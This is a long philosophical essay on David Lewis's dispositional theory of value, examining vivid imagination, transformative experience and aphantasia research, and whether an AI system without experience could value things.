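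These experiments support Velleman less than they might seem to. Shedler and Manis made only one side of the case vivid, whereas the fullest acquaintance would presumably be vivid throughout. If they had added colourful details to all sixteen arguments, the two effects might have cancelled out. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish that two equally full ways of imagining the farm would lead the accountant to different responses. It is a better warning about Lewis's method, since her picture of the farm will always be more vivid in some places than in others.

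### Combining the representations

Lewis's word "fullest" suggests that the accountant should use every representation rather than choose one. She should imagine how taking the calf away would seem to her and to the cow, in her first winter and in her tenth. This is good advice for someone making a decision, but a definition that relies on it also needs an account of how the representations combine.

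Suppose that imagining the farm from her own side moves her 6 points towards wanting to want it, imagining it from the cow's side moves her 5 points away, and reading a good description moves her 1 point towards it. If each counts equally, the average is about 0.7 points in favour. But if the calf's viewpoint is included, and imagining it also moves her 5 points away, the average becomes 0.75 points against. Whether farm life is a value for her would then depend on how many viewpoints we count, and the facts about the farm don't settle whether to count the cow and calf separately.

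People don't calculate averages when they imagine things. Perhaps the accountant would reach the same response however she divided her time among the viewpoints, as seems likely for friendship. Her response could then pass Lewis's own test, that further imagining would not change it, without any rule for combining the viewpoints. But if her response depended on which viewpoint she dwelt on, each response could be stable, and the test couldn't be used to choose between them.

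Perhaps a better mind than ours would not need to choose between ways of imagining an option. Quinn (2002), in *Carson, Value and the Good Life*, reports that Thomas Carson rejects full-information theories because of human limitations. Carson holds that if a caring and omniscient God created us for certain purposes, God's preferences are the standard for ours. If there is no such God, he falls back on preferences that are informed but not fully informed. Quinn objects that the theory gives definite answers only if we know a great deal about God's psychology. The fallback doesn't remove Velleman's problem either, since someone who knows only some of the facts still has to represent them in some way.

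### Limiting vividness to accuracy

A more promising reply starts from Sobel's idea that acquaintance matters because it gives an accurate impression of the option. We call an imagining vivid when it is detailed and also when it is stirring, but it can be one without the other. A dentist can picture an extraction in detail and feel calm, and a frightened patient may feel strongly while picturing very little. If accuracy is the aim, the accountant should imagine each part of farm life with about the force it would have if she lived it.

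Requiring accuracy handles Gibbard's dinner well. People who eat together don't normally see or think about each other's digestion, so someone who pictures it throughout the meal has an inaccurate impression of what the evening would be like, even though every fact they picture is true. Accuracy may also help with the problem of weights. If the accountant imagined each kind of hour in a farming life in proportion to how often it occurs, a novelist could no longer mislead her by choosing only the best or worst hours.

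But an hour of a daughter's wedding would then count for no more than an hour of paperwork, and people also care about the shape of a life as a whole, which no single hour contains. Matching the farmer's experience also leaves out the cow's. That may be right if the question is what the life would be like for the accountant, but Lewis's definition covers value in general, and the cow's experience is part of how things would be if the accountant had her farm. For a value such as the end of famine, which would affect millions, it is even harder to say whose experience an accurate imagining should match.

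### Leaving some questions open

Perhaps Lewis doesn't need one correct way to imagine each thing. In a comment on *Against utilitarianism*, a discussion of Sobel's argument on the forum LessWrong, a reader points out that a good definition of baldness shouldn't sort every head into bald or not bald. The reader was defending the idea that some lives, like the violinist's two, can't be ranked, but the point also applies to Lewis's definition. Something would be determinately a value if we would value it on every acceptable way of fully imagining it, and determinately not a value if we would value it on none. If we would value it on only some, there would be no fact of the matter.

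Shemmer would not accept this, because he requires a theory of well-being to give a determinate account of a person's good. One of his examples shows why someone might require that. A man's fully informed self goes through a religious conversion, which the information permits but doesn't require, and now wants the man to convert too. If the facts could have led him either way, it seems strange for the man's good to depend on which way he happened to go. But this is also a reason to accept some indeterminacy. If the informed self would have converted after one presentation of the facts but not after another equally good one, it is more plausible that a religious life isn't determinately good for the man than that his good depends on a single presentation.

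The more serious worry is that too few things would determinately be values. Almost anything has some aspect that would put people off if they dwelt on it long enough, as Gibbard's dinner example shows. If every accurate fact could supply an acceptable way of imagining a thing, some fact about digestion might keep friendship from determinately being a value. The suggestion therefore depends on the limit to accurate representations, which excludes many of the strange ones but allows more than one viewpoint.

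Lewis could tolerate the remaining indeterminacy, since he already thought that "value" has no single precise meaning. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) discusses people whose responses differ from one another's, whereas here a single person's responses differ. The accountant could still retreat in the way Lewis allows. She might first say that farm life is a value and then, after thinking about the calves, claim only that it is one when she imagines it from the farmer's side. Her brother could agree and still ask why the farmer's side should be the one that counts.

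## Whether imagination can stand in for experience

An accountant imagining life on a farm has to draw on experiences she has already had. She knows cold mornings, tiredness and the company of a dog, but she has never been responsible for eighty animals through a winter. In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) argued that having an experience is the best way, and perhaps the only way, to learn what it is like. A year later, in the symposium on value, he asked people to get acquainted with possible values by imagining them. If the earlier paper is right, people are least able to do this for ways of life they have never lived, which are the ones they most need to imagine.

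### Mary and the ability hypothesis

Lewis's 1988 paper answers an argument that Frank Jackson published in 1982. Jackson imagines Mary, who has normal eyes but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has never seen a colour. From black-and-white books and lectures, she learns every physical fact about colour and about what happens in people who see it. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. Many philosophers reject his conclusion, but Kind (2018) notes in *What Imagination Teaches* that nearly all of them agree that Mary could not have known what red was like while she was in the room.

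Lewis agreed too, but he denied that Mary learns a fact when she leaves. On his view, which Laurence Nemirow had proposed before him, she gains the abilities to remember seeing red, imagine it, and recognize it when she sees it again. This view is called the ability hypothesis. Similarly, someone can read everything about riding a bicycle and still fall off. When he learns to ride, he need not have discovered a truth that the books left out.

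In a postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) used an imaginary machine to illustrate how a description might not replace experience. One part of the machine stores statements and reasons from them. The other part makes a template of any pattern it encounters and uses the template to recognize that pattern later. Even with a complete description of an unfamiliar pattern, the machine might still need to encounter the pattern before it could make a template. Lewis suggested that people might be rather like this machine.

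The limit on what imagination can do without experience may come from how people are built, and differently built creatures might not have it. Lewis allowed that artificial traces of an experience could have the same effect as the experience. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, also reads him as holding that people normally need the experience to get the abilities, but could possibly have them without it. So Lewis's two papers don't contradict each other. Someone who had never kept a cow could in principle be fully acquainted with keeping cows, though it is uncertain how close human imagination can bring her to that.

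The ability hypothesis has many critics. Cath points out that someone who knows when or where something happened knows the answer to a question, which normally means knowing a fact. Knowing what it is like to see red looks like the same sort of knowledge. If so, Mary learns a fact. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, thinks that most writers have misread the hypothesis, because Lewis used the word "information" in a special sense when he denied that Mary gains any. The 1983 postscript suggests that by getting information he meant ruling out a possibility that was open before, as learning that a bridge is closed rules out its being open. Lewis claimed that Mary rules out no such possibility by seeing red.

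Lewis's theory of value doesn't depend on whether Mary learns a new fact when she first sees colour or only gains new abilities. Either way, she gains the abilities, and a person needs those to imagine a possible value well.

### Imaginative experiments

The 1988 paper lists the abilities to remember, imagine and recognize an experience. In place of remembering, the 1983 postscript lists the ability to predict one's own behaviour "by means of imaginative experiments". Lewis's example is Vegemite, a yeast spread. No lesson in chemistry or physiology could teach a person what it tastes like. But Lewis thought that a person who has tasted it can tell easily, and usually correctly, whether he would take more Vegemite ice cream after a first bowl. He imagines the taste and notices whether he wants more.

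The theory of value requires a similar ability. The accountant imagines the farm and notices whether she wants to want it. Her task is a little easier in one respect, because the man with the ice cream is predicting what he would do on another occasion, and tasting it could prove him wrong. If imagining the farm makes the accountant want to want it, she already has the response in Lewis's definition and doesn't have to predict how she will feel after moving there. She can still go wrong if she imagines the farm badly.

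In the example, imagination can also go slightly beyond experience. A man who has eaten Vegemite only on toast can probably imagine it with ice cream well enough to decline. He might be wrong, since salted caramel surprises many people who know both salt and caramel. But he is still less ignorant than someone who has never tasted Vegemite.

Kind's example of choosing a sofa suggests that we can learn from a mental image. A shopper who has just painted her living room golden brown can picture each sofa against the new walls and see which would look best. Jean-Paul Sartre thought that we can't learn anything from an image because it contains only what we put into it, but the shopper didn't put in the clash she sees between two colours. Sartre's objection is weaker still against Lewis's method, because the accountant wants to learn how she responds to the image, and her response isn't part of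 it. She may imagine three weeks alone on the farm and be surprised to find herself bored by the second week.

Lewis's two papers fit together well for people who have already experienced an option. Their experience enables them to imagine it later, under better conditions. A retired farmer can imagine February mornings while rested, and an addict can imagine the high while sober. The papers are harder to reconcile for people who have had no such experience.

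### Choices that change the chooser

The American philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that many of life's biggest choices put people in Mary's position. Paul's Mary has no special scientific knowledge, but she too cannot know what seeing colour will be like. A smaller case is the durian, a fruit that tastes unlike almost anything else. Some people love it and others find it repulsive, and Paul thinks you cannot learn what tasting it is like from eating other fruit.

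Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have known without having it, and personally transformative if it changes her point of view so deeply that her core preferences may change. For most people, tasting a durian is transformative only in the first sense. Paul thinks having a first child is usually transformative in both senses, and she makes similar claims about joining the army and undergoing major surgery. By having a child she means carrying it, giving birth to it and becoming attached to it. In her view, nobody can know beforehand what this is like, however many parents they question and however much time they spend with nieces and nephews.

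Paul wanted to know how anyone could make such a choice rationally and authentically. Applied to Lewis's method for finding values, her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To find out whether parenthood is a value for her, a childless woman must imagine what it would be like.
2. She can't imagine this until she has had a child.
3. Once she has had a child, she may no longer have the preferences she started with.
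4. So she can't find out beforehand, and what she finds out afterwards may not answer her original question.

This argument could show that the method fails without showing that the definition is wrong. There may be a fact about how the woman would respond if she were fully acquainted with parenthood, even if she can't discover it, just as there are facts about how a glass would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does.

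But the change in preferences also raises a problem for the definition, because parental love seems to consist partly of new preferences. A mother who loves her son cares much more about his fever than about her concert tickets. If the childless woman imagines this love so fully that she comes to care in the same way, imagining parenthood has changed her much as parenthood would have. If she still cares mainly about the concert, we may doubt that she has really imagined the love.

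Lewis can avoid part of this difficulty, because on his account the woman doesn't have to share a mother's desires. She only has to want to have them, as the addict wants a desire for sobriety that he doesn't feel. She can ask, as she is now, whether she would like to be someone who would gladly leave a concert for a sick child. Many people who wonder about having children seem to be asking something like this, and not just whether they would enjoy it. But to answer well, she needs some idea of what it is like to care that much, and Paul denies that she can have one.

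### Building new experiences out of familiar ones

Kind thinks that Paul gives up on imagination too early. Lewis held that having an experience normally gives people the ability to imagine it. Kind argues that in some cases people can imagine an experience first and learn from that what it is like. She calls this imaginative scaffolding. A hiker who has walked other desert trails, and has seen an oasis or even a photograph of one, can work out what the walk to a particular oasis would be like by adding to her memories, removing parts of them and changing others. Thomas Nagel denied that anyone could work out in this way what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Kind and Paul disagree about how many human experiences are as remote from us as the bat's.

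Paul restricts her claim to new *kinds* of experience. The next strawberry may be sweeter than any you have eaten, but she doesn't count eating it as transformative. Kind replies that it is hard to say when an experience is of a new kind. Climbers report that Everest changed their lives in ways they couldn't have understood beforehand. Yet a climber who has been up Kilimanjaro, and has used ice axes and oxygen masks, already knows danger, altitude and exhaustion. Climbing Everest is a new kind of experience for her only if we define kinds so narrowly that eating each strawberry might be one too. Kind admits that some cases could still be clear. The unclear cases aren't a problem for Lewis, because acquaintance can be more or less full and he doesn't need a sharp line between new and familiar experiences.

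Kind's main example is parental love. Most people without children have loved a parent, a friend, a partner or a dog, and she sees no reason why someone couldn't build an idea of parental love from these experiences. Some people find, when they first fall in love, that it is just what they had dreamed of. Others find it nothing like what they expected, but they may have imagined it badly. Imagining is a skill, and Kind suspects that few prospective parents practise it much. She admits that she hardly tried to imagine parental love before she had children. Failing after a few minutes of trying shows little about what is possible. Most people could not fold themselves into a glass box 20 inches high, but Kind once watched a street performer in London do it.

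This point is especially useful to Lewis, whose standard is the fullest imaginative acquaintance *humanly* possible. If the best human imaginers could imagine parental love before having children, full acquaintance with it doesn't require having a child, even if nearly everyone else would fail to imagine it.

Kind's examples of skilled imaginers include the inventor Nikola Tesla, who said he designed and ran machines in his head and then gave his workmen the measurements. The origami artist Satoshi Kamiya made a paper dragon with a thousand overlapping scales after picturing it finished and mentally unfolding it. But Tesla and Kamiya were imagining how parts fit together rather than how something feels, so their feats don't show whether imagination can stand in for experience.

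The animal scientist Temple Grandin comes closer. She designed more humane cattle-handling equipment by taking what she called a "cow's eye view" and running the equipment in her imagination with different breeds and in different weather. Experienced handlers doubted her designs, but the designs worked. This is good evidence that Grandin could predict what cattle would do, but weaker evidence that she knew what it was like to be one, since she could have predicted their behaviour well while being wrong about how things felt to them. Lewis listed imagining and predicting together because someone who has tasted Vegemite gains both abilities at once, but someone who imagines a life she hasn't lived may have one without much of the other.

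Practice is also harder to get than Kind's comparison with other skills suggests. Kind's son tried a trick serve at table tennis hundreds, perhaps thousands, of times before he could do it about one time in three. He could see at once whether each attempt had worked. Someone who imagines parental love can't check until she has a child, and by then she has made the choice. She can practise on smaller things, such as a new job or a week with somebody else's baby, and learn how reliable her imagination tends to be, but it isn't clear how much of that skill would carry over to parenthood.

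Kind has some evidence about parents themselves. When she presented her paper, a few people in the audience said they had seriously tried to imagine parental love before having children, and all of them said they had got it more or less right. This is encouraging, but they were judging after they had become parents, when it is difficult to remember what you once imagined without filling it in from what you now know.

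Kind leaves open whether successfully imagining an unfamiliar love produces the same feeling or only a similar one. This matters less on the ability hypothesis. If, when the love comes, a woman recognizes it as the one she had imagined, she already had a good part of what Lewis meant by knowing what it is like. But she can't check her imagining this way before the love comes.

Kind concedes that colour is her hardest case. She borrows a suggestion from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who points out that an untrained listener usually hears a chord as a single sound, while a trained musician can imagine an unfamiliar chord from the names of its notes. If experiences of colour also have a hidden structure, Mary might be able to build red out of experiences she has had. Kind grants that this rests on many assumptions. But she thinks that even if Mary can't do it, the exception is not very interesting,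 because few everyday decisions are like Mary's. That is a fair reply to L. A. Paul's worry about major life choices, although a person deaf from birth who is considering a cochlear implant does face such a decision. It helps Lewis less, since a definition of value should give the right result in rare cases too.

Cath takes a position between Paul's and Kind's. He holds that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, and that people can have partial knowledge of experiences they have never had, including those of people whose lives are very different from their own. This seems right, since a woman who has nursed a nephew through an illness and listened carefully to her friends knows more about what parenthood is like than she did at fifteen. Partial knowledge is enough to make her valuing better evidence of value, which is all that Lewis claims for his method.

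Some kinds of evidence add to what a person believes without adding to this partial knowledge. Kriegel, in *Imagination, Modal Knowledge, and Modal Understanding*, describes a woman who believes that two and two make four only because she keeps putting two pairs of apples in her picnic basket and finding four at the picnic. She has evidence for her belief but is missing something. Kriegel is concerned with beliefs about what is possible, and argues that imagination can give people a direct grasp of this even when reason alone would justify the belief. Something similar may be true of parenthood. A woman who knows only that most parents are glad they had children has a reason to think well of parenthood, but she might have no idea what they are glad about.

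### What "fullest possible" can mean

Lewis's definition requires the fullest possible acquaintance. On one reading, only people who have lived the option have this. That would bring Lewis close to Mill, whose competent judges have experienced both of the pleasures they compare. But this reading doesn't fit all of Lewis's examples. Nobody has ever lived in a world of perfect harmony, yet he says it might or might not turn out to be a value.

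People who have lived an option may also respond to more than the option itself. A father may be unable to wish that he had stayed childless, because that would mean wishing his daughter had never existed. His response is largely to her, so a childless man, who has no daughter to lose, can learn little from it about whether parenthood would be a value for him.

On another reading, "fullest possible" means as full as the person asking can achieve given the experiences she has had. Suppose that Mary, in her room, imagines colour as well as she can, but only poorly, and does not value seeing it. Seeing colour would then not be a value for her, and might become one as soon as she left the room. But it is much more natural to say that she had been missing something valuable all along.

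Limiting acquaintance to what a particular person can achieve seemed more reasonable for the sympathetic woman, whose own character kept her from imagining an obtuse life from the inside. Mary lacks only the experience of having seen colour, and nothing in her character keeps her from appreciating it.

Lewis could combine the two readings by taking the standard of acquaintance from people who have lived the option and the response from the person asking. Seeing colour would be a value for Mary if, being the person she is, she would want to want it once she could imagine it as well as people who see it every day. Lewis can say this because he thought that someone could have the relevant abilities without the experience. We can suppose that Mary wakes up able to imagine red but otherwise unchanged, and ask what she would value then. For things nobody has experienced, such as perfect harmony,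 the standard could be the best that humans can imagine from what people have experienced.

Parenthood fits this proposal less neatly. If imagining parental love involves coming to care as parents do, we can't give the childless woman the ability to imagine it without also changing what she cares about. How much this matters depends on how much she would have to change. If Kind is right that she could build this love in imagination from other loves she has known, the change may be slight, and there is probably a fact about what she would value. But if Paul is right that parenthood can make someone almost a new person, there may be a fact only about what the mother she became would value.

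Whether imagination can stand in for experience may well depend on what a person has already experienced. Someone who brought up her younger brothers has less to imagine about parenthood than someone who has never held a baby. The accountant has even less to imagine about farm life, since she has had most of the experiences that make it up, though in smaller amounts. She could learn a good deal more by spending a week on a farm in February.

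## Whether a system without experience can meet the condition

A large language model, a computer program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text, would learn nothing from a week on a farm in February. It can describe milking at five in the morning convincingly, because many farmers have written about it. But as far as anyone knows, it has never felt cold, tired or fond of an animal. If Lewis's condition requires a vivid grasp of what a life would be like, the model seems unlikely to meet it.

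Even if an artificial system met the condition and valued farm life, the accountant could still ask what that had to do with her. Whether such a system can be imaginatively acquainted with anything is mostly a question about minds. But even if it imagined farm life better than any human being, its valuing might not bear on what is valuable for people, because that depends on whom Lewis meant by "we".

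### The case for requiring feeling

In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) argues that someone who has never been moved by beautiful or horrific things is ignorant of those values. He means specific values, such as the beauty of Yo-Yo Ma's cello tone, not beauty in general. Just as people need to see cherry red to judge much about it, they need to encounter the beauty of the tone, which on Johnston's view involves feeling something. He allows that feelings come in degrees, down to what he calls "degree zero", and that a cool appraisal may be the right response to a drab office block. But someone who was cool towards everything would miss most of what there is to appreciate.

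Johnston came to this view partly by reading a lot of praise when he headed a philosophy department. Praise full of particular detail is usually a sign of real admiration, while praise that mentions only the usual virtues leaves us wondering whether the writer admires the person at all. Language models have made this sign less reliable, since they can produce detailed praise on request. This doesn't refute Johnston, because he was explaining how people come to notice such details, and a model may be able to produce them only because people who admired someone wrote them down.

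Johnston also argues that desire without feeling is a poor sort of desire. Adapting an example from Warren Quinn, he imagines having a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, though he has no interest in opening the doors and doesn't enjoy the feel of the knobs. The urge might get him to turn every knob in the building, but he would have no idea why he was doing it. He compares this with a sudden gift of clairvoyance that brings no images. Someone with this gift would be convinced that a man was sitting in the next room, without seeming to see or hear him, and would wonder why he believed it.

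Johnston argues that Lewis's second level of desire doesn't supply the appeal that a mere urge lacks. In his example, a professor has an automatic urge to shout obscenities in meetings. The professor comes to want the urge because he likes to seem unpredictable, but shouting still doesn't appeal to him. By contrast, a man who hates his addiction to internet chess understands why he plays, because he loves chess. The professor is not a counterexample to Lewis if valuing something requires wanting to desire it because of what it is like, since he wants the urge for the sake of his reputation. But this restriction makes the condition harder for a system without feelings to meet. What a thing is like would have to matter to the system in some way, and it isn't obvious how it could if nothing appealed to the system.

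Blaiklock (2023), in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*, discusses a creature invented by the philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni that, unlike Johnston's professor, has never had any feelings. They allow that it would understand something when it made evaluative judgements, but think it would miss the point of making them. Michelle Montague makes a similar claim about Data, the android in *Star Trek*, on the assumption that he has no emotions. She thinks he can know which things are valuable, but doubts that he can know what value is.

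Blaiklock agrees with them about creatures that have no emotions at all, but thinks imagination can make up for never having had a particular emotion. A woman who has never grieved can work out something of what grief is like from having loved and missed people. This resembles Kind's view that people can build an idea of parental love out of other loves. Both views suggest an argument against the artificial system that doesn't depend on any general theory of value. Imagining an unfamiliar life requires some familiar experiences to start from. Unlike the accountant, a system without experience has none, so more descriptions or a better method wouldn't help it.

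### Defining states of mind by what they do

The best case on the other side comes from Lewis's own philosophy of mind. In 1972, he proposed a form of functionalism, defining a state of mind as whatever occupies a certain causal role, that is, whatever has certain typical causes and effects. He had earlier compared states of mind to a combination lock's being unlocked. A lock is unlocked when it is in whatever state lets it open with a gentle pull. This may be an alignment of slotted discs in one lock and the state of an electronic circuit in another.

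In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis applied this view to two imaginary cases. A Martian has a hydraulic mind. When something injures him, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid, and he hates this and does all he can to stop it. A madman has the same brain state that other human beings have when in pain, but it makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to get rid of it. Lewis wanted to count both as being in pain, so he proposed that someone is in pain if he is in the state that occupies the role of pain in the appropriate population. Among Martians, that state is the filling of the cavities. The madman's state has the usual causes and effects of pain in human beings generally, though not in him.

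If fluid in the feet can be pain, there is no obvious reason why a computer state could not be. Some philosophers object that a theory like this leaves out how pain feels. Lewis (1983) replied in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* that it does not, since part of pain's role is to make people judge that they are in pain and recognize it when it returns. He had insisted in the original paper that pain is a feeling, so that a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of what it is like to be in that state.

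On Lewis's view, an artificial system whose states had the functional roles of cold, tiredness and affection would feel cold, tired and affectionate. It could then meet Johnston's condition as well, but it would have experience. Functionalism gives us a reason not to assume that artificial systems lack experience, but it doesn't show that they could meet the condition without it.

It can also be hard to say which population is appropriate for an artificial system. Engineers might run a thousand copies of a program and then alter all but one. If the altered copies are the appropriate population, the remaining copy might stop being in pain, or start, although nothing inside it had changed. Lewis could say that the appropriate population is the system as its designers first made it, but a one-of-a-kind system would be no easier to classify.

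#### Abilities without experience

A different argument from Lewis's work applies to systems that have no experience at all. On the ability hypothesis, someone could have the ability to recognize or imagine an experience without having had that experience. Lewis's pattern-recognizing machine normally gets its templates from the patterns it encounters, but an engineer could copy a template into a second machine, which would then have the same ability.

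A system without experience could more plausibly have some abilities than others. A system that learns from photographs and recordings can acquire something like templates for how a cow looks and sounds, but photographs contain no examples of being tired for a month. The ability to recognize an experience when it returns would also be of little use to a system that never had any. The ability to imagine matters most for Lewis's theory of value, and a functionalist will ask what imagining does. When the accountant imagines getting up in the dark in February, she recoils slightly and loses some of her enthusiasm. Imagining the morning has part of the effect on her that a real one would. If an inner state of an artificial system changed what the system wanted in a similar way, a functionalist would have some reason to call it imagining, though producing a paragraph about the cold would not be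 enough.

#### Whether the system could want anything

The system would also have to be able to desire, and to desire to desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that, according to most of the main theories of belief and desire, some existing systems have both. Their examples are language agents, in which a language model works with a stored record of observations, plans and goals. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put several of these agents in a simulated town. One agent's description included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other agents, asked them what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans.

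Robert Stalnaker held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On that view, the agent wanted to give a party. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett thought that to have desires is to behave in a way that makes sense as the behaviour of someone who has them, and it is hard to make sense of those conversations without mentioning the party. On Jerry Fodor's theory, a desire is an inner representation with a content and the right sort of causal powers, and the agent had one written in English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that Lewis's functionalism gives the same result, because he defined desire by what everyone knows about how it works, and the designers built these agents to work that way.

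Other theories make it harder for a system without experience to have desires or beliefs. If desiring that something be true means being disposed to take pleasure in its seeming true, a system without conscious feelings has no desires. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief, so on his view an agent that behaved in all the right ways but lacked experience would be a borderline believer. A theory that defined desire by the details of human psychology might also imply that the agents have no desires, because they work so differently from us.

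I would not rest much on the number of theories on each side.

Even the result for Lewis's theory is uncertain, because part of what everyone knows about desire is that people are usually pleased to get what they want. If that is part of desire's role, the agent's sentence about a party fills only some of the role.

Lewis's definition concerns what someone would value under full acquaintance, so a system's desire to want to live on a farm would have to depend on what it found when it imagined the farm. Providing a second-level desire without that dependence seems easy. A programmer could add a sentence to the agent's record stating that it wants to want to live on a farm, and the agent might then look for ways to acquire the desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that if artificial systems can have actual desires, they can have idealized ones too. This is plausible when idealizing means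 correcting a factual mistake, as in their example of someone who wants cherry pie and doesn't know he is allergic to cherries. It doesn't follow that the system could have the desires Lewis requires, because it might be able to take in every fact about the farm and still be unable to imagine living there.

Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who discuss Heathwood, suggest that an agent might count as genuinely attracted when its disposition comes from reasoning about its basic goals and not from something like an addiction. Johnston describes a case that counts against this suggestion. A lecturer giving a course on the philosophy of sport for the eighth time suddenly hears his own words as if he had overheard them in a bus station. He still believes that the course is worthwhile, and he finishes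 the lecture because he thinks he should. Nothing about the lecture attracts him, even though his reasoning is sound.

Johnston's argument has less force against Lewis than against someone who thinks that desire detects value. Johnston holds that feelings reveal how appealing things are, so a being without feelings has no way to find out. On Lewis's theory, valuing doesn't have to reveal anything. If the lecturer wants to want to teach, Lewis can count that as valuing teaching, however flat the lecturer feels. The objection from Blaiklock and Kind is harder for Lewis to answer, because it concerns the imagining that has to come before the valuing. If a system has nothing from which to build an idea of farm life, being able to want things doesn't help it.

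### People who imagine without pictures

People with aphantasia report no voluntary mental imagery, so they can help show whether imaginative acquaintance requires conscious images, which an artificial system may also lack. They still feel cold and fall in love, so they are not examples of minds without experience.

In an experiment at the University of New South Wales, 22 people with aphantasia and 24 people with ordinary mental imagery sat in a dark room and read frightening stories while electrodes measured how much they sweated. The readers with imagery reacted more and more as the stories went on, but the readings of those with aphantasia "pretty much flatlined", according to Education Career's *Spooky result in aphantasia test*. Frightening photographs affected both groups equally. Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, calls imagery "an emotional thought amplifier" in Neuroscience News'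 *I Ain’t Afraid of No Ghosts*.

The pattern is similar for pleasant feelings. In *The heart's eye*, a study of romantic imagery, vivid imaginers' hearts beat faster when they imagined an affectionate encounter, while people with aphantasia stayed physiologically calm. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* cites evidence that people with stronger imagery feel more empathy when they read a description of someone, but not when they see a picture. People with weak or no imagery resemble Sidgwick's champagne drinker, who knows what tomorrow will be like but isn't much affected by the thought.

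Other evidence suggests that thought without mental imagery can affect people. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* compared 95 people, divided into those with aphantasia, those in a simulation of aphantasia, and controls. They learned to associate a signal with something unpleasant, then were asked to imagine the signal repeatedly. Those with aphantasia had a detectable skin response on an average of 6.7 trials out of 10, against 7.4 for the whole sample. The groups did not differ significantly, but the data favoured no difference by less than two to one. In a survey of 267 people with aphantasia and 203 controls, *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* found almost the same overall level of symptoms after stressful events in both groups, though those with aphantasia had slightly fewer intrusive memories. Dolan (2024), in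 *New aphantasia research sheds light on the role of visual imagery*, reports that people with aphantasia enjoy stories as much as others do, though they feel less involved in them.

People with aphantasia can also do some tasks that seem to require imagery. In tests that ask whether two shapes are the same object rotated, they do about as well as other people but take up to 25 per cent longer, according to *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?*. They may reach the answer in some other way, or they may form something like an image without being conscious of it. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* describes activity in the visual cortex that varied with what people were trying to imagine, although they saw nothing in their mind's eye. If some of the work of imagining goes on unconsciously in people, it might also go on in a system that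 has no consciousness at all. But these people have spent their lives seeing things, and the unconscious activity may depend on that experience.

The evidence about moral judgement is less direct. Ji and Radomsky (2026) asked 32 people with aphantasia and 48 people with normal or strong imagery to write and elaborate on a sentence wishing harm on someone they loved. Writing such a sentence can make people feel that they have done something wrong, or that the harm has become more likely. Ji and Radomsky suggest that people with aphantasia may be less vulnerable to these reactions. This may be an advantage, since writing the sentence doesn't endanger anyone.

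Imagery also seems to affect people's judgements about sacrificing one person to save several. In *The perspective-simulating mind*, Ernst, Kronbichler and Meyer (2026) gave 156 people one of two such dilemmas. Participants found it far more acceptable to divert a runaway trolley with a switch than to push a man off a footbridge in front of it. In earlier experiments, people disapproved less of such sacrifices when a visual task interfered with their imagery. People seem to picture the person who dies more than those who live, so their imagery may be vivid but unbalanced.

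For Johnston's purposes, a lack of feeling is a closer comparison than a lack of imagery. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, a 2014 study of people who have trouble identifying their own feelings, also reviews research on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that is important for emotion. When these patients consider a dilemma about killing one person to save several, they sweat less than other people and are more likely to accept the killing. So a lack of feeling probably changes how people respond to what they imagine, but it doesn't stop them from responding. This research doesn't establish whose response is better.

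If the accountant had aphantasia, her friends would have no good reason to take her desire for a farm less seriously. She could still know what a cold morning is like without being able to picture one. Lewis's condition is more plausible if it requires a grasp of what things are like, with or without mental images. An artificial system would then not fail the condition just because it had no mental images. But the accountant's grasp of cold mornings comes from having been cold, and the studies of aphantasia give no reason to think that she could have acquired it without that experience.

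### Whose values they would be

Suppose an artificial system becomes fully acquainted with friendship and doesn't value it. Lewis defines value by what "we" would be disposed to value, and even the strongest claim he thought a speaker might make covers only human beings. So the system's indifference wouldn't be a counterexample, and neither would a Martian's. Likewise, if the system valued being copied a million times, being copied could be a value for systems of its kind without being one for us.

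Lewis's theories of mind and value refer to populations for different purposes. In his theory of mind, whether the Martian is in pain depends on what plays the role of pain among Martians. The truth of a human being's claim that something is a value depends, in his theory of value, on the people she is speaking for. A functionalist can therefore grant an artificial system a complete set of feelings and desires, as Lewis does the Martian, without giving it any role in determining what is valuable for the accountant.

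A speaker could choose to include an artificial system in the group she speaks for. Lewis allowed weaker claims about value, including one that covers only the speaker and the person she is talking to. If the accountant tells a chatbot that solitude is a value, she might mean to include it. But Lewis's "we" depends on its members being alike in what they would want to want. People who argue about value usually suppose that they are alike in this way, and the accountant would need some reason to suppose it about the chatbot. Its answers may sound like hers because it learned from what people like her wrote, so the resemblance doesn't show that it would want to want the same things.

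She could also include only the systems that agree with her. This would be harmless, but their agreement wouldn't support her view, because she would have excluded any that disagreed.

Johnston would object to settling disagreements by narrowing the group. If a tea gives one person pleasant hallucinations and has no effect on another, we can simply say that it is hallucinogenic for the first. He thinks beauty is different. If Yo-Yo Ma's playing doesn't move someone, we suspect that she is missing something, not that it is beautiful only for us. Lewis can agree about a system that has never been able to imagine or feel anything, because it hasn't met his condition, so its indifference doesn't count. He would narrow the group only if the system met the condition and was still indifferent.

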